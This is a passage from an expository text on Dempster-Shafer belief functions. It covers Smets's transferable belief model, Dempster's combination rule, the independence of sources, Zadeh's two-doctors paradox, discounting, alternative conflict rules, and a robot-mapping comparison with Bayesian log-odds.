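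In Smets's murder case, a witness whose testimony has a reliability of 0.7 says that the killer is a man. Before hearing this, the judge considered a man and a woman equally likely. A Bayesian would calculate the probability that the killer is a man as 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and Wagner's rule gives the same result. For Smets, the judge's belief that the killer is a man is 0.7, and the other 0.15 would be relevant only if a random process had selected the killer from a population that was half male. If Phil and Tom are the only male suspects, the 0.7 supports the claim that one of them is the killer. When the judge learns that Phil is innocent, all of it transfers to Tom.

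A Bayesian will say that the judge had an opinion before the testimony, and that ignoring it wastes information. Smets's answer suits a court better than an insurer, since a court may not convict a suspect just because people like them commit most crimes.

Smets wanted to avoid a criticism by the philosopher Isaac Levi, which is close to Laskey's. If both the codes and the outcomes have probabilities, one has to justify keeping the code probabilities unchanged when new information about the outcomes comes in. Smets illustrates the problem with an army camp that has three posts. An officer picks one of three soldiers at random to guard one of the posts. The first soldier always goes to post 1 or 2, the second may go to any post, and the third always goes to post 1. An attacker who knows all this has a belief of 1/3 that the guard is at post 1, because only the third soldier is certain to be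 there.

The attacker then sees that post 2 is empty. The first soldier, if picked, must now be at post 1 as well, so the belief in post 1 rises to 2/3. A probabilist would object that the empty post is also evidence about which soldier the officer picked. Suppose the first soldier nearly always chooses post 2 and the second nearly always chooses post 3. The empty post then almost rules out the first soldier, and the probability of post 1 is only about 1/2. Smets replies that the attacker has no probabilities for the soldiers' preferences, and so has no basis for revising the 1/3 for each soldier. He argues that saying such probabilities exist, even if they are unknown, already claims some information. He concedes that someone who accepts them should use lower and upper probabilities, and that Levi's criticism then applies.

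The credal set still appears in this model, but Smets derives it from Bel, whereas the lower-probability approach starts with the set and derives Bel from it. Smets's pignistic probabilities, which he uses for betting, depend on how finely a person divides the outcomes. For example, splitting Catholic northerners into more and more groups would bring the pignistic probability of "northerner" towards 0.8, its plausibility. According to Smets, the probability functions from all possible divisions together make up the credal set.

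Without codes or chances, the masses need another source of meaning. Smets says that belief can be observed only indirectly, through decisions. But a person's bets on one list of outcomes are not enough to determine their masses, because many mass functions lead to the same pignistic probabilities. An observer would also have to see how the bets change as the list becomes finer or coarser.

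## Dempster's rule for combining independent evidence

Suppose the listener also notices the stranger's voice. With probability 0.6 it is a southern accent, which only southerners have. With probability 0.4 the stranger has a cold, which anyone could have. The voice therefore puts mass 0.6 on "southerner" and 0.4 on X. The phrase put 0.7 on "Catholic", 0.2 on "southerner" and 0.1 on X. In 1967 Dempster gave a rule for combining two such sources.

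### Intersecting sets and multiplying masses

The listener now has two related sets, Y₁ and Y₂. Y₁ contains the four phrases, with probabilities u₁ and compatibility mapping Γ₁. Y₂ contains the two explanations of the voice, with probabilities u₂ and compatibility mapping Γ₂. If the two sources are independent, the probability of a pair is the product u₁(y₁) × u₂(y₂). A speaker is compatible with the pair only if compatible with both members, so the compatible set is the intersection of Γ₁(y₁) and Γ₂(y₂). For example, the piety paired with a southern accent is compatible only with Catholic southerners.

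| | Southern accent (0.6) | Cold (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic phrase (0.7) | Catholic southerner, 0.42 | Catholic, 0.28 |
| Regionalism (0.2) | Southerner, 0.12 | Southerner, 0.08 |
| Slang (0.1) | Southerner, 0.06 | X, 0.04 |

The three cells containing "southerner" total 0.26. The combined masses are 0.42 on Catholic southerners, 0.28 on "Catholic", 0.26 on "southerner" and 0.04 on X. Belief in "southerner" rises from 0.2 to 0.42 + 0.26 = 0.68, and the plausibility of "northerner" falls from 0.8 to 0.32. Belief in "Catholic" stays at 0.7 because the accent has no bearing on religion, but 0.42 of the mass is now assigned specifically to Catholic southerners, whom neither source could have identified alone.

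Sometimes the two compatible sets have no outcome in common. In the murder case that Denœux uses, a witness who was sober with probability 0.8 saw a man. Suppose investigators also find a blond hair, and Mary is the only blond suspect. The hair points to the murderer only if someone had cleaned the room beforehand, which has probability 0.6. A sober witness and a clean room would together rule out all three suspects, so they cannot both be true. The rule removes this pair, which has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and divides the probabilities of the other pairs by the remaining 0.52.

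Removing these pairs makes the sources dependent. Anyone who learned that the room had been cleaned could then infer that the witness was drunk. Denœux answers that independence applies to the probabilities before anyone compares the two sources. Comparing them rules out some pairs, and the rule conditions the product probability on their exclusion.

In terms of masses, Dempster's rule is

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(A) = Σ m₁(E) m₂(F) / (1 − K), over all E and F whose intersection is A

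for every nonempty A. K is the conflict, the sum of m₁(E) m₂(F) over all E and F that do not overlap. If K = 1, every pair is impossible and the rule gives no result. In the accent example K = 0, so no rescaling was necessary.

Under Dempster's rule, a source with all its mass on X leaves the other source's masses unchanged. If one source has all its mass on E and the other has all its mass on F, the combination has all its mass on E ∩ F. If only one source has all its mass on a single set, the rule becomes Dempster conditioning on that set.

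### Why the order does not matter

A listener with many clues has to combine them one after another, so it would be awkward if the order affected the result. Applying Wagner's rule twice had exactly this drawback. To see that Dempster's rule avoids it, we can use a fourth way of writing down a mass function, the *commonality function*:

Com(A) = Σ m(E), over the focal sets E that contain all of A

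Commonality is harder to interpret than belief or plausibility, but it turns combination into multiplication. For every nonempty A,

Com₁₂(A) = Com₁(A) × Com₂(A) / (1 − K)

The proof uses the fact that the intersection of E and F contains A exactly when E and F both contain A. The combined commonality of A is therefore the sum of m₁(E) m₂(F) over all such pairs, divided by 1 − K. This sum is the product of two separate sums, one of m₁(E) over all E containing A and one of m₂(F) over all F containing A.

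For the set "Catholic", the phrase gives a commonality of 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. The voice gives 0.4, because X is the voice's only focal set that includes both kinds of Catholic. The product is 0.32, which equals the sum of the combined masses on "Catholic" (0.28) and X (0.04).

We can get the masses back by adding and subtracting commonalities of larger sets:

m(A) = Σ (−1)^|E−A| Com(E), over the sets E that contain A

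For "Catholic" this gives 0.32 minus 0.04 for each of the two three-member sets that contain both kinds of Catholic, plus 0.04 for X, which equals 0.28, as before.

If we combine three sources, the final commonalities are proportional to Com₁(A) × Com₂(A) × Com₃(A), whatever the order. The masses must add up to 1, which fixes the constant, so every order gives the same masses. Dempster notes in his 2007 paper that one can also keep the mass on the empty set throughout and rescale only at the end.

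In the earlier example with two ambiguous phrases, one put 0.7 on "Catholic" and the other put 0.6 on "southerner". Applying Wagner's rule to them in each order gave Catholic southerners 0.771 and 0.785. A listener who regards the phrases as independent can combine the masses first and apply Wagner's rule once. The posterior is then 0.136 for Catholic northerners, 0.759 for Catholic southerners, 0.048 for Protestant northerners and 0.057 for Protestant southerners. This posterior doesn't depend on the order of the phrases, but it differs from both earlier answers.

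Commonalities can also reduce computation. With 20 outcomes there are more than a million subsets. If all of them were focal sets, combining two sources pair by pair would take about a trillion multiplications, whereas multiplying commonalities takes about a million, plus the work of converting between masses and commonalities. A single outcome's commonality equals its plausibility, so someone who only wants to know which outcome is most plausible can multiply the sources' plausibilities for each outcome without calculating the combined masses. Denœux recommends this shortcut for large problems.

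### Hooper's two witnesses

The simplest use of the rule predates Dempster's paper by almost three centuries. In *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, Hooper imagines a report that the hearer has just gained £1,200. If the reporter deserves five sixths of full certainty, the report is worth as much as a certain £1,000. A second, equally credible witness supplies five sixths of the missing £200, leaving 1/36 of the full amount missing, so the two witnesses together give 35/36 of certainty. A third raises this to 215/216.

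Dempster's rule gives the same numbers. Let A be the proposition that the ship has arrived. Each witness's testimony puts mass 5/6 on A and 1/6 on X. The intersection of A with either A or X is A, so mass stays on X only if both witnesses are unreliable, which has probability 1/36.

Shafer (1986), in *The combination of evidence*, calls this the simplest example of combining evidence with belief functions in a way that is not Bayesian. A Bayesian would also need the prior probability of the arrival and the probability that an unreliable witness would report one. Suppose an unreliable witness reports an arrival half the time, whether or not the ship is in. With a prior of 1/2, two reports make the arrival about 99% probable, slightly more than Hooper's 97%. With a prior of 1%, they make it only about 55% probable, because two mistaken reports are then a serious alternative to an unlikely arrival.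 Hooper's figure, 35/36, is the probability that at least one witness is reliable, judged before considering how improbable the story is. It is a lower bound on the posterior only if the story does not change the odds that the witnesses are reliable.

### Combining a prior with a mass function

An ordinary probability function is a mass function whose focal sets are single outcomes. Suppose we combine a prior p with a mass function m. A single outcome x intersected with E is x if E contains it, and is empty otherwise. The mass that ends up on x is therefore p(x) times the total mass of the focal sets containing x, which is Pl(x). After rescaling,

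(p ⊕ m)(x) = p(x) Pl(x) / Σ p(z) Pl(z)

where the sum runs over all outcomes z. The result is again an ordinary probability function, so one precise source is enough to close every gap between belief and plausibility.

The formula has the same structure as Bayes's theorem, which multiplies each outcome's prior by its *likelihood*, the probability of the data if that outcome is true. The two agree if Pl(x) is proportional to the likelihood. In Jacobs's disease example, 5% of people have the disease, and the test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 40% of those who don't. We can represent a positive result by putting 5/9 on "disease" and 4/9 on the whole set. "Disease" then has plausibility 1 and "no disease" 4/9, the same ratio as 90% to 40%. Combining this with the prior gives a probability of disease of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 4/9), or about 10.6%, the same as Bayes's theorem gives.

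Other mass functions give the same answer. Putting 0.6 on "disease", 0.1 on "no disease" and 0.3 on the set of both gives plausibilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and the posterior is again 10.6%. Without a prior, the two mass functions give "disease" different support, 0.56 and 0.6. This difference disappears after combination with a precise prior, because the result depends only on the ratios between the plausibilities of single outcomes.

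A second positive test multiplies the plausibilities again, and the probability of disease rises to about 21%. Bayes's theorem gives the same probability if the two test results are independent among people with the disease and among people without it. Walley (1987), in *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence*, identifies which ways of turning observations into belief functions allow Dempster's rule to combine statistically independent observations, and which make Dempster's rule consistent with Bayes's rule.

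Dempster counts Bayes's formula as a case of his rule and argues that it too requires independent sources, namely the prior and the data. He says this assumption is "implicit and rarely examined" in Bayesian work. It fails if the evidence already takes the prior into account, as the linguist's phrase probabilities do.

### What makes evidence independent

In 1967 Dempster defined independence of sources by the usual statistical product, but he conceded that its real-world meaning was hard to describe. Non-overlapping random samples clearly qualify as independent, but the opinions of different people who share some experiences do not. His 2007 paper requires that the sources be "mutually non-compromising", a phrase that mostly restates the requirement.

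Shafer asked for "entirely distinct bodies of evidence" and for a list of outcomes detailed enough to show how they interact. In a later paper he described the ideal as items of evidence that depend on separate small worlds of experience. Judging a neighbour's honesty, for example, takes a different kind of knowledge from judging the age of a beam, and a mistake about one would not suggest a mistake about the other. *The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning* starts from a general formula for combining what several agents know, then adds assumptions of probabilistic independence to obtain a generalised version of Dempster's rule.

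The accent example shows that independence is hard to judge. Whether the listener misheard the phrase seems unrelated to whether the stranger has a cold. But the regionalism would show that the speaker is a southerner, and a southerner probably has a southern accent. Suppose all southerners have the accent and the listener would notice it even through a cold. If the listener still assigns probability 0.6 to the accent and 0.2 to the regionalism after considering all the evidence, the pair "regionalism and southern accent" has probability 0.2, not the 0.12 given by the product rule. The probability that at least one of the two clues shows the speaker to be a southerner is then 0.6 instead of 0.68, so a posterior of 0.62 for "southerner" would be consistent with the evidence. For Wagner's listener, then, the combined belief is a lower bound only if the product rule still gives the right probabilities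 for the pairs after all the evidence is considered. Shafer's reading has the weaker requirement that the two arguments can fail independently.

Seidenfeld (1981), in *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions*, criticized the rule on this point. In his main example, two instruments take a series of paired readings. The errors of each instrument follow a known distribution, but nobody knows how strongly the two instruments' errors are correlated. Neither instrument's errors alone contain any information about the correlation, so in each case all the mass stays on the whole set of possible correlations. Combining the two leaves complete ignorance about the correlation, although the pairs can reveal a great deal about it. Seidenfeld calls building a joint distribution from separate ones "a dangerous technique".

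Someone can also make the opposite mistake and count the same evidence more than once. From one series of coin flips, we could calculate the share of heads in the first ten flips, in every second flip, in every third flip and so on. These summaries support somewhat different conclusions about the coin's bias, but they add nothing once we know the number of flips and the number of heads. Combining them as separate pieces of evidence would make us seem to have far more evidence than the flips contain.

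Shafer's condition rules out both mistakes. The readings should be combined as pairs, since each pair is independent of the others, and the flips should be counted once. Seidenfeld asks how anyone can tell in ordinary cases whether evidence is independent. In Shafer's analysis of his Kansas house, for example, one clue came from stubs in the attic and another from a neighbour's testimony about the building's past use. A Bayesian has a definition of independence and can also calculate with dependent evidence, to which Shafer's rule does not apply.

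Shafer replied that Bayesian conditioning needs the same sort of judgement. To replace P(A) by P(A|B), a person has to judge that learning B, in the way they learned it, has no further bearing on A. This judgement cannot be derived from the probabilities. The prisoner who conditions on "c will die" and forgets how the jailer chose what to say gets it wrong.

The reply shows that both theories require judgement, but not that they are equal. A Bayesian who suspects the jailer of favouring one answer can add that suspicion to the model as a number. Someone using Dempster's rule has to reorganise the evidence into independent parts, which may not be possible.

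### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a report warrants support of 0.7, but the listener mistakenly treats it as two independent reports. The uncommitted part falls from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so support rises to 0.91. If the listener counts the report five times, support exceeds 0.99.

Counting the overheard phrase twice causes a worse error. Combining its masses with themselves gives 0.63 on "Catholic", 0.08 on "southerner", 0.01 on X and 0.28 on Catholic southerners. The 0.28 comes from pairs in which one count takes the phrase to be a Catholic one and the other takes it to be the regionalism. These pairs can occur in two orders, each with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. They are impossible because the stranger uttered only one phrase, but the rule, which uses only the masses, keeps them because the two sets overlap.

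Hooper's own application has a similar weakness. He supposed that an oral report keeps 100/106 of its credibility each time someone passes it on, so that about half is left after twelve steps. If ten such chains agree, his rule for concurring witnesses gives a credibility of 1023/1024. But if all ten chains began with the same eyewitness, the credibility cannot exceed that of the eyewitness, which is 100/106, or about 0.94, however many chains agree.

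When we can identify the shared part, we can re-sort the evidence into independent items. Suppose two neighbours both say that the stranger is Catholic. Each relies on the same parish register, which deserves support of 0.5, and on their own observations, which deserve 0.4. Each neighbour's testimony then leaves 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 uncommitted and has support 0.7. Treating the testimonies as independent counts the register twice and gives 0.91. But there are three separate items, the register and two sets of observations, and together they leave 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18 uncommitted, so the correct support is 0.82. Shafer demonstrated this re-sorting in a paper he submitted to an artificial intelligence conference in 1984. The organisers rejected it, and it appeared in print only in 2016.

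### When the dependence is unknown

Often nobody can say how much two sources share. Cattaneo, in *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, therefore considers every way of assigning joint masses to pairs of focal sets that preserves each source's own masses. Dempster's rule is the case in which every joint mass is a product. For the phrase and the accent, the possible beliefs are:

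| Proposition | Lowest | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Southerner | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.8 |
| Catholic southerner | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 |

Two reports that each support "Catholic" with 0.7 could give anything from 0.7, if they always fail together, to 1, if they never do.

Cattaneo proposes choosing the joint masses with the least conflict and, among those, the ones that leave the mass on the largest sets, measured by the average log₂ of set size. A repeated report then counts once. In the accent example there is never any conflict, and the criterion gives "southerner" a belief of 0.6, the same as the accent alone. But belief in "Catholic southerner" could be anything from 0.3 to 0.4, because the criterion ranks all these solutions equally. Cattaneo recognises that such ties occur and leaves the choice open. He also showed that no rule of this family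 can both count repeated evidence once and give the same result in any order of combination.

*Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) introduces the *cautious rule*, which first breaks each mass function down into simple support for individual propositions. For each proposition, the cautious rule takes the smaller of the uncommitted parts, whereas Dempster's rule would multiply them. If two reports each leave 0.3 uncommitted, their combination also leaves 0.3, so support stays at 0.7.

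For the two neighbours, the cautious rule also gives 0.7. It doesn't count the register twice, but it ignores the second neighbour's own observations, so its result is below the correct 0.82. The rule avoids double counting only when the sources support the same proposition. If one source supports "Catholic" and another supports "southerner", the cautious rule gives the same result as Dempster's, even if the sources depend on each other.

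The linguist's masses raise a more serious difficulty because they are not a combination of simple support functions. Breaking them down requires uncommitted parts of 1/8 for "Catholic", 1/3 for "southerner" and 2.4 for "Catholic southerner". A value above 1 works as negative support, which Smets described as a debt of belief. Here it cancels the mass that the other two components would place on Catholic southerners. If the listener uses the cautious rule to add a source that contains no information, its uncommitted part is 1 for every proposition. The rule therefore replaces 2.4 with 1, which removes the debt. The result puts about 0.58 on Catholic southerners, although the linguist's masses assigned nothing to them. Denœux acknowledges this behaviour and argues that most belief functions in applications break down into ordinary support.

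The cautious rule also requires each source to leave some mass on X, so it cannot combine two ordinary probability functions directly. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure*, try to cover every belief function. They convert each mass function into a list of values between 0 and 1, one for each subset. They then combine the lists with an operation such as the minimum and convert the result back into masses. The values for single outcomes come from the pignistic probability, which depends on how finely the outcomes are divided, so the combined masses may well depend on this too.

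## Conflicting evidence and the rescaling step

The phrase and the accent never contradicted each other. Now suppose that an acquaintance who did not hear the phrase tells the listener that the stranger is Protestant, and that this testimony deserves support of 0.5. It puts mass 0.5 on "Protestant" and 0.5 on X. Dempster's rule intersects the sets and multiplies the masses as before:

| | Protestant (0.5) | X (0.5) |
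|---|---|---|
| Catholic phrase (0.7) | Impossible, 0.35 | Catholic, 0.35 |
| Regionalism (0.2) | Protestant southerner, 0.10 | Southerner, 0.10 |
| Slang (0.1) | Protestant, 0.05 | X, 0.05 |

The conflict K is 0.35, because a stranger who used a Catholic phrase cannot be Protestant. The rule drops that cell and divides the others by 0.65. Belief in "Catholic" falls from 0.70 to 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. Belief in "Protestant" falls from 0.5, based on the acquaintance's word alone, to 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23.

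A lower bound can fall when new evidence arrives. The 0.70 was a bound given the phrase alone, and the acquaintance's testimony makes it less probable that the phrase was a Catholic one. A posterior of 0.6 for "Catholic", which would have contradicted the listener's earlier judgements, is consistent with the new ones.

Cattaneo shows that belief can fall only when there is conflict, and that the combined belief in A is never less than (Bel(A) − K)/(1 − K), where Bel is either source's belief function. Here the combined belief equals that minimum, 0.54. Some conflict was unavoidable because the two sources' beliefs in "Catholic" and "Protestant" add up to 1.2, and no single belief function can keep both. By Cattaneo's result, at least 0.2 of the joint mass must fall on contradictory pairs, however the sources depend on each other. The other 0.15 of the conflict comes from assuming that the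 sources are independent.

K is a poor measure of disagreement. If we combine the prior over the four kinds of speaker with a copy of itself, K is 0.7, because two draws from the same distribution usually differ. Dempster calls conflict "neither uniformly good nor bad". He notes that conflict is typically close to 1 in Bayesian inference, and the same harmless conflict arises when his method is applied to counts of successes. Conflict is a warning only when the sources, taken separately, support contradictory conclusions.

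### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to the rescaling in 1979. *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example* (Boivin, 2022) restates the version from Zadeh's 1984 review of Shafer's book, in which two doctors examine a patient. The first gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01, while the second gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01.

| | Concussion (0.99) | Tumour (0.01) |
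|---|---|---|
| Meningitis (0.99) | Impossible, 0.9801 | Impossible, 0.0099 |
| Tumour (0.01) | Impossible, 0.0099 | Tumour, 0.0001 |

K is 0.9999. Dividing the one remaining cell by 0.0001 gives "tumour" a belief of 1.

The objection is that the rule turns near-total disagreement into certainty about a diagnosis that both doctors thought very improbable. The result would be the same if both doctors had given the tumour one chance in a million instead of 0.01. A reader also cannot tell from the rescaled masses that the conclusion rests on one ten-thousandth of the original product.

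Zadeh (1986) recasts the theory in terms of database tables in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*. Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) use such tables in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* to test whether two sources can be combined. Each row of the table stands for an individual, and each source has a column listing the values it considers possible for that individual. The share of rows containing a given entry in a source's column must equal the mass that source assigns to it. Two sources pass the test only if some such table exists in which their entries overlap in every row. The two doctors fail because "meningitis" overlaps with neither of the second doctor's diagnoses.

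This test is too strict. The listener's phrase and the acquaintance's testimony also fail it, because at least 0.2 of their joint mass must conflict. The earlier disease example fails because the prior for "no disease" exceeds the plausibility that the positive result gives it, yet Dempster's rule produces the correct Bayesian answer in that example. In *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Yen (2013) replies with a different table model, in which masses are conditional distributions, and argues that Zadeh's conjecture about which evidence can be combined does not restrict Dempster's rule in that model.

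### Are the inputs at fault?

Multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same result. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the conditions under which it is correct to multiply two reported probabilities and rescale. Both reports must be accurate posteriors from the same prior, and the observations behind them must be independent given the truth. With a uniform prior over the three diagnoses, a Bayesian who accepts these conditions also becomes certain of the tumour.

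This happens because the first doctor gave concussion a probability of zero and the second gave meningitis a probability of zero. If both are right, only the tumour is left. According to Boivin, Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the surprising result comes from how Zadeh modelled the situation, not from the rule.

Another criticism, made in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, is that the rule gives some sources "dictatorial power". Suppose, for example, that one source puts 0.6 on "Catholic northerner" and 0.4 on "Catholic", and another puts 0.9 on "Protestant" and 0.1 on X. K is 0.9, and rescaling returns the first source's masses unchanged, so the second source has no effect. But the first source had given "Protestant" a plausibility of zero, and Bayesian conditioning cannot raise a prior of zero either.

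According to this reply, the rule has no special fault, but that doesn't make the answer useful. A doctor who leaves concussion off a list rarely means that it is impossible. Suppose each doctor gives the omitted diagnosis one chance in a thousand and subtracts it from the favoured one. Multiplying and rescaling then gives the tumour about 5% and the other two about 48% each. With one chance in ten thousand, each of the three diagnoses gets about a third. The conclusion depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can assess reliably, which is a problem for Bayesians as well.

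### Discounting for reliability

*Discounting* adjusts for a source that may be unreliable. If a source is reliable with probability r, we multiply each of its masses by r and move the remaining 1 − r to X. The acquaintance's testimony already had this form, since it was equivalent to a flat statement that the stranger is Protestant, discounted with r = 0.5.

Suppose each doctor is 90% reliable. The first doctor's masses become 0.891 on meningitis, 0.009 on the tumour and 0.1 on X, and the second's are the same with concussion in place of meningitis. The products that do not conflict are:

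- Meningitis: 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891
- Concussion: 0.1 × 0.891 = 0.0891
- Tumour: 0.009 × 0.009 + 2 × 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.001881
- X: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

The masses on the nonempty sets add up to 0.190081, so K is about 0.81. After rescaling, meningitis and concussion each have belief of about 0.47, the tumour has about 0.01, and about 0.05 of the mass stays on X. This is a sensible summary because one of the doctors is probably wrong and we don't know which.

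It takes very little doubt to undo the paradox:

| Reliability of each doctor | Belief in tumour | Belief in meningitis, and in concussion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 99.99% | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.47 |

The tumour is the leading diagnosis only if each doctor is wrong in fewer than about one in ten thousand cases. Doctors that reliable would disagree like this so rarely that a tumour might be the best explanation.

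The drawback is that someone has to supply r. If we choose it after seeing a result we dislike, the conclusion no longer depends on the evidence alone. It is better to base r on the source's track record. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability from past decisions, separately for different kinds of case, because a source can be dependable in one setting and misleading in another. When a past combined decision was wrong, a source's estimated reliability rises if it had moved the combination towards the truth and falls if it had moved it away. On 16 benchmark datasets, with decision trees as the sources, the full method ranked above eight other methods based on belief functions, and the historical weights contributed more than any other component. But the method needs sources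 that give many judgements with known outcomes, so it doesn't help in Wagner's example, where the listener has heard only one phrase from a stranger.

### Putting the conflict somewhere else

Other proposals change the rule. Smets leaves the conflicting mass on the empty set to signal that the truth may lie outside the list of outcomes. In the doctors example, 0.9999 stays on the empty set and 0.0001 on the tumour, which suggests that the patient has a fourth disease. *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* (Pichon and Denœux, 2010) describes this as the usual rule in Smets's model and gives it a new justification based on the principle of committing to no more than the evidence requires.

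Without rescaling, the order of combination still doesn't matter, and the mass on the empty set records the conflict. But that mass may mean that the list of speakers is incomplete or that a source is wrong, and its size alone doesn't show which. It can also grow when there is no problem. Combining three identical copies of the prior over the speakers leaves 0.9 on the empty set, even when the list is complete. Anyone who wants betting probabilities that sum to 1 still has to rescale in the end.

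Ronald Yager's 1987 rule assigns the conflicting mass to X, treating it as ignorance. In the linguist problem, this lowers the belief in "Catholic" from 0.54 under Dempster's rule to 0.35 and raises its plausibility from 0.77 to 0.85. In the doctors' case, 0.9999 of the mass goes to X, so the result retains almost nothing of their opinions. The plausibility of a tumour becomes 1, although both doctors considered it improbable.

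Yager's rule also depends on the order of combination. Suppose we have three independent reports of strength 0.5, two for "Catholic" and one for "Protestant". If we combine the two Catholic reports first, the final belief in "Catholic" is 0.375. If we start with one report of each kind, it is 0.5, because the rule has already moved their conflict to X, where it counts as ignorance, and the last report moves half of that mass to "Catholic". Dempster's rule gives 0.6 in every order. We could avoid the problem by moving the conflict to X only after combining everything, but then we would have to keep the masses from before that step in case more evidence arrived.

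A rule by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade instead moves each conflicting product to the union of the two sets. The product for "meningitis" and "concussion", 0.9801, then goes to "meningitis or concussion". Boivin reaches the same masses by assuming only that at least one doctor is right. This suits the doctors' case well because it keeps their shared doubt about the tumour.

| Treatment of the doctors' conflict | Meningitis: belief and plausibility | Tumour: belief and plausibility |
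|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Dempster's rule, 90% reliability | 0.47 and 0.52 | 0.01 and 0.06 |
| Smets: leave it on the empty set | 0 and 0 | 0.0001 and 0.0001 |
| Yager: move it to X | 0 and 0.9999 | 0.0001 and 1 |
| Move it to the union | 0 and 0.99 | 0.0001 and 0.02 |

Boivin's assumption and the rule of Dubois and Prade differ when sources agree. If two witnesses both say "Catholic" and we assume only that at least one is right, their degrees of support multiply, as in Hooper's chain of reports, so the combined support is less than either gave alone. Dubois and Prade avoid this by using unions only for pairs that conflict. But in the example with three reports, the union of "Catholic" and "Protestant" is X, so their rule gives the same results as Yager's and also depends on the order in which the reports are combined.

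### When rescaling is correct

Tammet and colleagues describe a process for which the rescaled numbers are exactly right. One source supports a claim and another opposes it. Each independently has decisive evidence, with probability, say, 0.8 for the supporter and 0.3 for the opponent. A source with decisive evidence is always correct, and otherwise its statement is uninformative. The two cannot both have decisive evidence, so the simulation discards any draw in which they do and draws again.

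Both sources have decisive evidence in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of draws, and these conflicting draws are discarded. Only the supporter has decisive evidence in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of draws, which is 56/76, or 73.7%, of those that remain. Dempster's rule gives the same belief. Neither source has decisive evidence in another 18.4% of the remaining draws, which raises the plausibility to 92.1%. The simulated frequencies were 73.6% for belief and 92.1% for plausibility.

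For the listener and the acquaintance, 35 of every 100 draws would pair a Catholic phrase with a reliable report that the stranger is Protestant, which cannot happen in a real encounter. Of the 65 possible draws, 35 imply that the stranger is Catholic, which gives 35/65, or about 0.54.

Rescaling would be wrong for a process in which conflicting results can occur together. Suppose one search has a 0.8 probability of finding a passage that supports a claim, and an independent search has a 0.3 probability of finding one that contradicts it. Both searches can succeed, since a passage may be mistaken, so no outcome needs to be discarded. The probability that only the supporting passage turns up is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The rules of Smets and Yager give the claim the same belief for these masses.

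Tammet and colleagues tested the effect of using the wrong probability in a simulated betting game at even odds. In this game, the sources could not both be decisive, and a fair coin settled the cases where neither was. A player who used the pignistic probability gained 0.227 bits per round, the most possible, while a player who used the unrescaled product as a probability lost 0.068. A gain of one bit means doubling one's money.

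Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle Zadeh's example with an electronic circuit that combines two such sources, and report that its output "clearly invalidate[s]" the result of Dempster's rule. But a circuit can only show what follows from the process it implements, and the simulation shows that the rule is right for a different process. Whether to use the rule therefore depends on which process better resembles the evidence at hand. For the doctors, the sampling process would discard 9,999 of every 10,000 draws. Someone in the one remaining case has more reason to doubt that the doctors are infallible than to accept the tumour, and this doubt can be quantified by discounting.

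### A comparison in robot mapping

Robots often map a building by dividing the floor into small cells and using laser readings to judge whether each cell is occupied or free. The usual Bayesian method adds the log odds from successive readings. Another method gives each reading a mass function and combines these functions with Dempster's rule. Readings often conflict, especially at the edges of walls, where some indicate "occupied" and others "free".

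Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, found that earlier comparisons had set the strength of a single reading separately for each method. They instead chose the masses so that the pignistic probability after one reading equalled the Bayesian probability. For example, if a reading makes a cell 88% likely to be occupied, they assign a mass of 0.76 to "occupied" and 0.24 to "occupied or unoccupied". In their simulation with several robots, belief functions produced boundaries 12% sharper than the Bayesian method before this adjustment and 22% less sharp after it.

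With matched readings, the Bayesian method did better in all 15 runs of every simulated condition, on every measure. The differences in accuracy were small:

| Test | Cells correct, Bayesian | Cells correct, Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated robot | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Three simulated robots | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| Laser data from an Intel laboratory | 89.7% | 87.3% |
| Laser data from a Freiburg university building | 96.0% | 95.1% |

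The choice of map hardly mattered for navigation, since both kinds led to a successful route in 99.8% of 500 route-planning problems. In simulation, Yager's rule produced boundaries 24% to 31% less sharp than Dempster's did, because it repeatedly treated conflict at the walls as ignorance.

Berlenko and Krinkin attribute the Bayesian advantage mainly to the rescaling. This is doubtful, because dividing every mass by 1 − K leaves their ratios unchanged. The matching is a more likely cause. Under Dempster's rule, the plausibilities of single outcomes multiply from one reading to the next. The 88% reading gives "occupied" a plausibility of 1 and "free" 0.24, a ratio of about 4.2 to 1, while the Bayesian method multiplies the odds by about 7.4. So although the two methods agree after one reading, each further reading has less effect under Dempster's rule.

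A second test supports this explanation. When Berlenko and Krinkin matched the plausibility ratios instead, for a single simulated robot, the difference in accuracy almost disappeared and Dempster's rule gave slightly sharper boundaries. They report in the abstract that Dempster's rule had the better Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) and in the conclusion that the Bayesian method did, but the sign of the reported difference favours Dempster's rule. All these measures evaluate single probabilities, so the comparison does not show whether a robot could make good use of the gap between belief and plausibility.

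## Three ways to bring a prior together with the evidence

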